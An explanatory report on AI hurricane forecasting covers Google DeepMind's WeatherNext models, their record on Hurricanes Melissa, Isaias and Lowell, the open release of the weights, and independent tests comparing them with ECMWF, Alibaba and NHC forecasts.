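Jamaica was on alert before any forecast of a Category 5 storm. A tropical storm watch was in force there on 21 October, a week before landfall. By the morning of the 23rd, the government had issued a hurricane watch for the whole island, according to an NHC advisory copied in a forum post (nitpicked, 2025). The official forecast that afternoon was for Melissa to reach Category 4 within four days.

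Much of this warning time came from Melissa's slow movement. Early forecasts placed the storm close to Jamaica by 23 October, and the NHC urged people to finish preparing by then. The storm stalled, giving them several more days. The advice became more urgent as the forecast strengthened. On the 25th the NHC told Jamaicans to complete all preparations that day. At 5 am on the 26th, more than two days before landfall, it told them to "seek shelter now".

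Forecasting Category 5 rather than Category 4 probably made little difference to what people needed to do. When Papin first forecast Category 5, he stressed that there was "very little practical difference" between the overall effects of the two. The forecast on 23 October was more useful for Jamaica, because Melissa was still weak and disorganized then and might not have looked dangerous. Google's ensemble and the regional hurricane models clearly supported that forecast.

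Google DeepMind writes that the NHC's early warning allowed Jamaican officials to mobilise resources and coordinate evacuations. It quotes Evan Thompson, head of Jamaica's meteorological service, as saying that early evacuation and better preparation save lives. The article does not give the number of people evacuated or an example of a decision that depended on the AI model.

In Hunt's interview, Alet said that "the additional day of warning" had allowed life-saving preparations in Jamaica. The study found an average gain in accuracy of one day over many storms, but there is no evidence that the model gave Jamaica its warnings a day earlier. The dates of the watches make this unlikely for the first alerts.

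Melissa caused enormous losses despite a good forecast. The Watchers' summary of the final report lists 45 deaths in Jamaica and 8.8 billion dollars in damage, about 41% of the country's annual economic output. The sea rose by 2.1–3.3 metres, and one site recorded 817 mm of rain. The storm destroyed or damaged tens of thousands of homes and other structures, and an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, followed in flooded areas.

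Melissa crossed eastern Cuba the next day as a Category 3 hurricane. Authorities there had evacuated nearly 700,000 people, according to WMO's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands*. The final report lists one death in Cuba. Four people died in the Dominican Republic, and two more died in Florida when an aircraft supporting the relief effort crashed, bringing the death toll to 95.

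The other 43 deaths were in Haiti, which the centre of the storm never crossed. Up to 934 mm of rain fell there, and rivers flooded. Better forecasts of a hurricane's track and maximum wind offer limited help against such flooding. The NHC had warned of flash floods and landslides in Haiti since its first forecast, and by 23 October it was calling them catastrophic.

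## The open release and tests by outsiders

On 6 August 2026, the day the study appeared in *Nature*, Google DeepMind released three models for anyone to download. Until then, outsiders could study the forecasts Google published or send starting conditions to a model on Google's servers. Now they can run the three models on their own computers and modify them.

| Model | Grid spacing | What it is | What it takes to run |
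| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 28 km | The model in the study | Under a minute per 15-day forecast on one TPU, or more than an hour on a conventional processor with about 50 GB of memory |
| WeatherNext 2 | 28 km | The update that went into operation in October 2025 | Probably much the same |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | 111 km | A single small network | A small graphics card, an ordinary processor or a free online notebook |

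According to kashif in *WeatherNext 2*, the model also forecasts the wind 100 metres above the ground. That is roughly the height of a wind turbine's hub.

Hugging Face's *weathernext2 mini* lists a Creative Commons Attribution licence for the small model's weights (the values learned in training). This licence allows any use, including commercial use, if the user credits the source. The code has the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The documentation describes the small version as a research model that does not replace official warnings, and says it should start from ECMWF's operational analysis, not ERA5.

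### What the referees asked for

The release settled most of a dispute recorded in the peer review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. The code that came with the first manuscript showed how to use the model and process the storm records, but it contained neither the network nor its weights. One referee said the code was not enough to understand the architecture and training. Another pointed out that nobody could run it without a list of the software it needed, and asked for a smaller model or at least some sample output so that the referees could try the tracker. A third feared that the code would stay within the NHC and Google DeepMind, which would hold back forecasting centres elsewhere. Only one referee was satisfied, reasoning that a reader could combine the code with GraphCast's already public code and train a version of the model.

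The authors then supplied the code for the storm maps and the tracker. They promised to release the weights, the full code for running the model and "a minimal training pipeline" once the paper was accepted and published. They explained the delay by saying that the network was nearly identical to GenCast's, whose code was public, and that they were still preparing their rewritten version for release. They also said that the training system depended on TPUs and was too large for a referee to replicate, that the model had performed well in live use, and that referees could query it through a public interface.

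These are reasonable grounds for trusting the forecasts, but they don't help a referee understand why the model works. Someone using a remote interface can check any forecast but can't retrain the model without the storm records to see what changes. In the second round, a referee ran the demonstration notebook without difficulty and noted that the architecture and weights were still missing.

Google DeepMind has kept the main promise. Google's public repository lists model code, pretrained weights and demonstration notebooks, but not the training pipeline, so it is unclear whether outsiders have received the pipeline.

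Google also says that users can "reproduce our published results". Reproducing the tests on 2023 and 2024 requires networks that were not trained on those seasons. The version of WeatherNext Cyclones that kashif ran on Hurricane Milton was trained on data up to the end of 2024, so 2025 is the first season on which that version can be fairly tested.

### Forecasts of the weather around hurricanes

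In October 2026, researchers from the insurer AXA, the French computing institute Inria and Sorbonne University published a test that included Google's WeatherNext 2, the successor to the model in the *Nature* study. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI ensembles with ENS on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. WeatherNext 2 appears only in their tests on 2025, which cover 53 of the storms. Its forecasts came from Google's public archive. The archive's licence allows commercial use, which matters to a company like AXA, but the licence for GenCast's published weights does not.

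For each storm, the researchers used 49 members of a 15-day forecast that began at least 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed. They used TempestExtremes to locate the storm in the forecast weather and did not use the model's separate cyclone outputs.

The researchers scored the position forecasts using the whole ensemble. They smoothed the members' positions at a given time into a probability map. The score is the negative logarithm of the map's value at the storm's true position, so lower is better. Unlike the error of the ensemble mean, this score works when the members split into groups, as those of ENS did for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025.

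| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | ENS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average position score | 12.13 | 12.55 | 13.06 |
| Share of 41 storms on which the model scored best | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| Share of members that contained the storm | 79% | 78% | 66% |

The score is logarithmic, so the gap of 0.93 between WeatherNext 2 and ENS means that WeatherNext 2 typically assigned about 2.5 times as much probability to the true position as ENS did. It assigned about 1.5 times as much as GenCast. WeatherNext 2 beat ENS on about 90% of the storms and GenCast on 61%.

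The last row of the table bears on the dispute over cyclone formation, because its forecasts began before the storms had any recorded winds. The *Nature* authors had told a referee that ENS forms cyclones too readily, but in these forecasts ENS produced the storm in fewer members than either AI model. These findings could both be true, because Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that did become hurricanes, so their test doesn't penalise a model for forecasting cyclones that never form. They also could not tell whether their tracking method put ENS at a disadvantage.

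WeatherNext 2 also forecast the weather around the storms better than GenCast and ENS. Its CRPS for wind, pressure and geopotential was better than theirs both worldwide and in a box around each storm's path, and its lead over ENS was larger near the storms. The researchers also tested how well each model placed the strongest winds by comparing the windiest tenth of the forecast area with the windiest tenth of the analysed area, whatever the actual speeds. WeatherNext 2 did best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then ENS. As in the *Nature* study's weather tests, the reference was ECMWF's operational analysis, which may slightly favour Google's models at short lead times.

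The forecast peak winds were still too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues took the highest 10-metre wind on each member's weather map and compared the ensemble's average with the analysis. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had similar low biases at short and intermediate lead times, while ENS's bias stayed below 10%. The analysis is itself a low benchmark, with peak winds averaging only 19.5 metres per second (38 knots), partly because its grid is coarse and partly because the average includes days when the storm had faded.

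The winds and pressures in both Google models' forecasts were closer to ERA5 than to the operational analyses used at the end of training. The researchers suspect that the earlier training on ERA5 still influences the forecasts, but they have not shown this. It is plausible because 557,000 of the 575,000 training updates for WeatherNext Cyclones used ERA5.

This low bias affects the weather fields that Chalumeau and colleagues used, but not the intensity forecasts that the NHC receives, which come from the cyclone maps. Anyone who estimates wind damage from the weather fields in the open archive could therefore underestimate it.

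The ensemble was also overconfident about the wind near storms. The analysed wind should be stronger than all 49 members of a well-calibrated ensemble about 2% of the time, and weaker than all of them equally often. Both outcomes were too common for the two Google models at intermediate lead times. Forecasts that were too weak can explain why the wind was too often stronger than every member, but not why it was also too often weaker, which suggests that the members were too similar. The members of ENS, by contrast, were too spread out.

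Ensemble members that misplaced a storm also tended to get its wind wrong, with correlations of about 0.4 for the two Google models. The *Nature* study had found almost no such link in its cyclone outputs, but it compared ensemble means at single lead times, while Chalumeau and colleagues averaged each member's errors over its whole forecast.

### The link between wind and pressure

Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether a network trained on separate scores combines wind and pressure realistically. They paired the strongest wind with the lowest pressure in each member at each time. Then they ranked the winds and the pressures separately and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean stronger wind always went with lower pressure. Ranking removes the effect of a uniform bias, because making every wind 20% weaker would not change the order.

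The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the operational analysis. One of the *Nature* referees had suggested this kind of test, calling the authors' checks on derived quantities a less direct way to measure how variables depend on each other. The result supports the authors, because WeatherNext 2 nearly matched GenCast without learning the whole state of the atmosphere jointly, as GenCast does.

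The test is fairly lenient, though. It pools storms of all strengths, so a model can get a strong correlation largely by distinguishing hurricanes from weak storms. It does not show whether the model gives the right wind speed for a storm with a pressure of, for example, 950 hectopascals.

### A benchmark that counts lost storms

*TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark for track and intensity forecasts one to five days ahead. Each forecast is for a storm that already exists and whose position and strength are known. The benchmark tests models on the storms of 2023 and uses the US entries in IBTrACS as the true values, as in the *Nature* study. Anyone who submits a model must provide its code, its weights and details of its software environment.

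A *Nature* referee had complained that the study's paired test favours models that lose track of difficult storms. TCBench addresses this by filling in the missing forecasts with persistence, which assumes that a storm will stay where it is and keep its current strength. Suppose one model follows 60 of 100 storms with an average error of 100 km, and another follows 95 with an average error of 150 km. If persistence is off by 600 km, the first model has an overall average error of 300 km and the second about 173 km. A test limited to storms that both models followed could still rank the first model higher.

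All the models had smaller track errors than persistence. ECMWF's AIFS did best beyond 24 hours, largely because it lost fewer storms, while the US global ensemble had the best probabilistic score for track.

The intensity forecasts were much less useful. At short lead times, every model did worse than assuming no change, and the forecasts became useful only at lead times of 24–48 hours. The US ensemble tended to be the most accurate, slightly ahead of the best uncorrected AI model. Only one system showed any skill at predicting rapid intensification, and only at lead times of two to four days. It combined Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, with a separate intensity correction.

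These results seem to conflict with the *Nature* study, because TCBench also includes FNV3, Google's cyclone model, on storms from one of the study's two test years. This may be partly because persistence starts from the observed intensity. The study's main comparisons adjust Google's forecasts to that intensity, whereas Gomez and colleagues apparently scored the forecasts as supplied. They also discuss the AI models mainly as a group, and most of those models were not trained on storm records. Their conclusions about intensity are therefore weak evidence against Google's model in particular.

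### Correcting an existing model

An approach that needs fewer resources is to keep an existing weather model and learn to correct its storm forecasts, as was done with Pangu-Weather. ECMWF has done this with AIFS. The correction by Maier-Gerber and colleagues predicts the error in an AIFS intensity forecast from the forecast track and intensity, together with the wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential around the storm. It consists of a set of decision trees that use summary figures and a neural network that uses maps centred on the storm. The researchers trained both on storms from 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on rapid intensification, and tested them on the storms of 2025.

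| Forecast of maximum wind, 2025 | AIFS | AIFS with correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bias (knots) | almost −29 | about −2 |
| Average error (knots) | roughly three times as large | about 11 |
| Average error in rapid intensification (knots) | about 70 | about 23 |

The average error of about 11 knots was statistically indistinguishable from FNV3's. The 20.9-knot figure given earlier for rapid intensification probably covers only the two basins where the NHC issues forecasts. If the comparison used Google's live forecasts, the released system might have a small advantage, because many of those forecasts came from the first tracker.

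The correction does less than Google's model. It improves the maximum wind and central pressure but not the track, and it does not forecast wind radii. The version in the 2025 test corrects a single forecast and so gives no probabilities. ECMWF has since applied a prototype to its AI ensemble for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026. The correction does not yet use satellite images or the heat stored in the ocean, which could help with the hardest cases.

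The Chinese company Alibaba took a similar approach with Baguan-cyclone. In *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much of the weak-wind problem comes from the grid. They read storms' peak winds off ERA5 and off an ECMWF analysis with a grid of about 11 km. In the North Atlantic, the average error was 22 knots for ERA5 and 17 knots for the finer analysis. A finer grid helps, but 17 knots is still a large error for an analysis of past weather.

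Baguan-cyclone instead learns intensity from the storm records. It divides a forecast map from Alibaba's global weather model into regions small enough to keep neighbouring storms apart, and predicts a maximum wind for each. A second network produces a probability map of the storm's centre and takes the average position, so the centre can lie between grid points. The system then uses the maximum wind predicted for the region that contains the centre.

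Niu and colleagues report that this correction reduced track errors by 16% and intensity errors by 34% across six ocean basins, compared with the uncorrected model. Their detailed track figures show smaller gains. In the western North Pacific, the error fell from 60.9 to 53.0 km at 24 hours (13%) and from 157.1 to 147.9 km at 72 hours (6%). In the North Atlantic, it fell by only 3% at 72 hours.

The weather observatory of Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast, began using the system in July 2025. Over the typhoon season, the system's average errors were 85.61 km for track and 6.20 metres per second (12 knots) for intensity. Its intensity error was half that of the next-best AI model, but the comparison covered general weather models such as Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS, mostly in older versions, and did not include Google's cyclone model. Niu and colleagues say the forecasts supported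 the evacuation of 97,000 people during Typhoon Co-May, but do not say whether officials would have acted differently without the forecasts.

### Whether co-training is necessary

The corrected AIFS shows that a weather model can produce competitive intensity forecasts without itself being trained on storm records. The *Nature* paper had argued that a separate cyclone module would have too little data to learn from, but ECMWF's correction matched FNV3 after training on only nine years of storms. Nine years was probably enough because the AIFS forecast already contained most of the relevant information, and the correction only had to learn how to interpret it.

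This doesn't show that co-training is useless. AIFS and Google's model produce different weather forecasts, so one system could have the better weather forecast and the other the better way of inferring intensity. A fair comparison would train a separate correction on WeatherNext's fields and compare it with the network's own cyclone maps, so that both methods use the same weather forecast. The study's ablations did not include this experiment, but outsiders can run it using the open release, and a correction like ECMWF's should take fairly little compute to train.

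The main difficulty would be finding suitable training data. A network trained on the storms of 2016–2024 would probably make unusually small errors on them, so a correction fitted to those forecasts would be too small for new storms. Researchers would need networks trained only on earlier years, or several more seasons of live forecasts.

Until someone runs that experiment, the choice depends partly on what is easier to maintain. The *Nature* study favors one network because it is simpler to manage and improve. Maier-Gerber and colleagues see an advantage in separate parts that different teams can develop in parallel. A weather service that already has a good global model can add a correction without retraining it, but would have to check the correction after each major upgrade. Google's network has the advantage of supplying track, intensity and wind radii together for every ensemble member.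 Neither ECMWF nor Alibaba has yet demonstrated all of that, but a correction could learn wind radii from the same storm records.

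## The 2026 hurricane season

In 2026, Google's live forecasting system produced 1,000 scenarios for each storm instead of 50, to better estimate unlikely outcomes. By September, Google's Weather Lab site also had an experimental 64-member ensemble from a newer model, WeatherNext 3, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The Atlantic had few storms on which to test either of them. A very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, limited the Atlantic to ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). An average season has 14 named storms and seven hurricanes. The Pacific was busier than usual, so most of the 2026 evidence comes from there.

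### How WeatherNext 3 differs from the model in the study

WeatherNext Cyclones gets its data on current weather only from ECMWF's analyses. These take hours to produce, and the newest one available is always 6–12 hours old (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). The WeatherNext 3 model also uses hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. The images arrive after about an hour. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the model can use images from 08:00 to 13:00, together with a short ECMWF forecast that started at 06:00.

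| | WeatherNext Cyclones | WeatherNext 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New forecast | Every 6 hours | Every hour |
| Starting data | ECMWF analyses | ECMWF data and satellite images |
| Grid spacing | 28 km | About 11 km for most surface weather, 28 km higher up and for cyclones |
| Layers in the main network | 24 | 32 |
| Separately trained networks | 4 | 2 |
| Standard ensemble | 50 members | 64 members |

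The satellite images could ease the National Hurricane Center's timing problem. A run for 12:00 could in principle be ready soon after 13:00, before the official forecast comes out at 15:00, so forecasters would no longer have to adjust the 06:00 run. The extra hourly runs are less useful for hurricanes several days away because, according to Google, they extend only 48 hours ahead, while the main six-hourly runs extend 15 days.

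Because WeatherNext 3 has only two networks, it also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to represent uncertainty about the model itself. In a live forecast, each ensemble member has different parts switched off at each step. In training, the forecasts compared in the score have the same parts switched off, so the network can't rely on dropout for its spread, and the live ensemble is wider than the one it learned to produce. Rasp and colleagues wanted this extra spread because a network makes smaller errors on its training data than on new weather, and so learns to be overconfident. The test by AXA and its partners had found this kind of overconfidence in WeatherNext 2's winds near storms.

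Rasp and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3 forecasts cyclones substantially better than the study's model. The live results from 2026 can't yet confirm this, because most of them predate WeatherNext 3's public launch on 3 September, when Google published *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

### Franklin's mid-season figures

James Franklin, the retired NHC branch chief, scored the season's forecasts up to 6 September. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, published the results four days later. Franklin is a co-author of the *Nature* study, so the scoring was not independent.

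Google's model had smaller track errors than the official NHC forecast and all the other guidance in the comparison. Its advantage over the official forecast was largest at long lead times, with errors about 30% smaller at five days. If the official error was similar to the 207 km of the 2025 eastern North Pacific season, that difference would be about 60 km.

Franklin's figures combine the Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the central Pacific. No Atlantic storm had become a hurricane by then, so the long-range result probably depends mostly on Pacific storms. In 2025, Google's five-day track errors were 22% smaller than the official ones in the eastern North Pacific but slightly larger in the Atlantic. The 2026 figure is consistent with the 2025 Pacific result and is weak evidence that the model's five-day forecasts have improved in the Atlantic.

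WPLG Local 10 calls Google's model the best publicly available guidance for track, but Franklin's figures leave out both ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model. Omitting the AI model is important because its track forecasts in 2025 were about as accurate as Google's.

For intensity, Google's model did well against HAFS and about as well as the official forecast. HCCA, the corrected consensus, was the best guidance. Matching the official forecast may be progress, because in the eastern North Pacific in 2025 the official intensity forecast was better than the model's at every lead time. The upgraded tracker, which was introduced in late September 2025, could explain some of the improvement, but the storms were also different.

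Lowry (2026) reported on 16 October, in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, that a later update from Franklin still showed Google's model to be more accurate than the official track forecast across all storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. These figures are preliminary, and the NHC's final verification is probably some months away. Franklin's scores also exclude the western North Pacific, as did the study's evaluation of 2025.

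### Isaias: a good track forecast

Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October. It was then a Category 2 hurricane, with winds of 105 mph (91 knots) according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It had peaked at Category 3, with winds of 120 mph (104 knots).

Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, roughly 300 km west of Destin. Google's model predicted a track towards the western Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

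The weather technology company HurriLab compared the ensembles' track forecasts. It used a fair energy score, which accounts for the members' distances from the real storm and from each other, and removes the advantage that a large ensemble gets from its size. The current versions of Google's model scored almost the same and were clearly ahead of the rest. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service came next. The two physics-based ensembles, ENS and the US GEFS, were far behind, with track errors more than twice the five-year average.

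Three days ahead, Google's forecasts of the landfall time were right to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles had the storm arriving at least 24 hours too late. If forecasters had relied on a landfall time that was 24 hours too late and never corrected it, a hurricane warning would have given 12 hours' notice instead of the usual 36.

Google's versions scored nearly the same, which suggests that the choice of version mattered little for this storm's track. Because the fair energy score removes the effect of ensemble size, the near tie doesn't show whether 1,000 members were more useful than 50 or 64.

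HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led the NHC's adoption of AI models and is another co-author of the *Nature* study. Lowry quotes him as seeing "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades". A favorable choice of metric can't explain a full-day gap in landfall timing, but one storm isn't enough to establish the model's usual advantage.

The NHC's official forecast moved east more slowly than Google's. The NHC shifted its track east on 7 October, two days before landfall, but EconoTimes reports that the new track still lay west of Google's ensemble mean and HCCA, which were both closer to the eventual landfall.

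NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that Google's model predicted the intensity of Isaias less accurately than the centre's blended forecast did. The same was true for Melissa a year earlier.

### Lowell: small errors and erratic runs

Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September. During the 72 hours before its closest approach, the track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the two islands at risk of a direct hit.

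Up to 8 September, Google's model had much smaller average track errors for Lowell than any competing forecast, including the official one. But its early runs jumped around before settling on the eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had "homed in" on the correct track faster, and with steadier timing.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The average error covers forecasts for many moments in the storm's life. Franklin's judgement concerned successive forecasts for a single moment, the closest approach to Hawaii. Even for a single moment, though, a forecast can have a smaller average error and be harder to use. In this invented example, two forecasters predict six times, at six-hour intervals, where a storm will cross a coast. The numbers are distances in kilometres from the true crossing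 point, with negative values to the west:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average error | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erratic | −140 | +20 | −110 | +30 | −70 | +10 | 63 | 122 |
| Steady | −130 | −110 | −90 | −70 | −50 | −30 | 80 | 20 |

Officials might order an evacuation within 100 km of the forecast crossing point. With the erratic forecast, they would order a town at the true crossing point to evacuate at the second forecast, cancel the order at the third and reissue it at the fourth. With the steady forecast, they would issue the order once, at the third forecast, and keep it in place. The erratic forecast would lead to an order six hours earlier, but some people may have turned back before officials reissued it.

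A larger ensemble probably wouldn't prevent such jumps. If the members' east–west positions have a standard deviation of 200 km, chance alone typically moves their mean by 25 km with 64 members (200/√64) and 6 km with 1,000. Much larger shifts between runs must come mainly from something the members share, such as the starting analysis.

A forecaster or a simple program could smooth out the jumps by averaging successive runs, but the forecast would then respond more slowly to a real change. If a forecaster moves the official track halfway towards the latest guidance each time, and the guidance shifts by 100 km and stays there, the track is still 25 km short after two cycles. If the guidance shifts back after one cycle, the track will have moved 50 km unnecessarily instead of 100 km. This caution seems to have helped with Lowell and reduced accuracy somewhat with Isaias.

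### What forecasters add

WPLG Local 10 writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because evacuations and other expensive decisions depend on each forecast. The official forecast can therefore have a larger average track error than Google's model and still be the better basis for a warning. This argument weakens as the gap grows, and 30% at five days is a large gap. Testing it would require measuring how much Google's forecasts and the official ones change between cycles over whole seasons.

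Brennan also stresses the work of turning a storm forecast into a forecast of its hazards. People in a coastal town can't tell from a storm's track and maximum wind how high the sea will rise or which streets will flood. Google's cyclone outputs do not include storm surge, and forecasters would still have to do most of this work even if the track were perfect.

Forecasters also contributed to the model's score, because Franklin evaluated GDMI, the version adjusted to their estimate of the storm's current position and intensity.

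Many forecasters are uneasy about relying on a model when they can't tell how it produces its forecasts. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer". Lowry said forecasters also don't know why such models fail. A good record over hundreds of forecasts is a sound reason to trust a model without an explanation, as long as the next storm resembles the earlier ones. An explanation matters more for an unusual storm, because past scores are then a poor guide.

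NHC forecasters do not expect AI to replace them. Asked about this in the National Weather Service interview before the season, Hogsett answered with "a resounding 'no'", arguing that experts must make sense of a growing number of models and explain the risk to the public. In a CNN story carried by KION, John Cangialosi called AI "an amazing tool" that makes mistakes like every other approach. The official track forecasts now have larger errors on average than the AI's, so AI's mistakes alone don't show that forecasters are still needed. Hogsett's argument is stronger, and the intensity results support it, since the HCCA consensus did better than Google's model alone.

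The NHC also has a public duty to issue forecasts and has to defend them afterwards, whereas Google describes WeatherNext 3 as experimental, provides its forecasts "as-is" and tells users to follow official alerts.

Rapid updates make that duty harder. Lowry told Meszaros that AI developers can improve a model within months or even weeks, whereas physics-based models get an upgrade once a year at best. According to Hogsett, this pace means forecasters must keep re-examining why a model produced its result. A new version may be more accurate on average but may fail in different situations from the old one.
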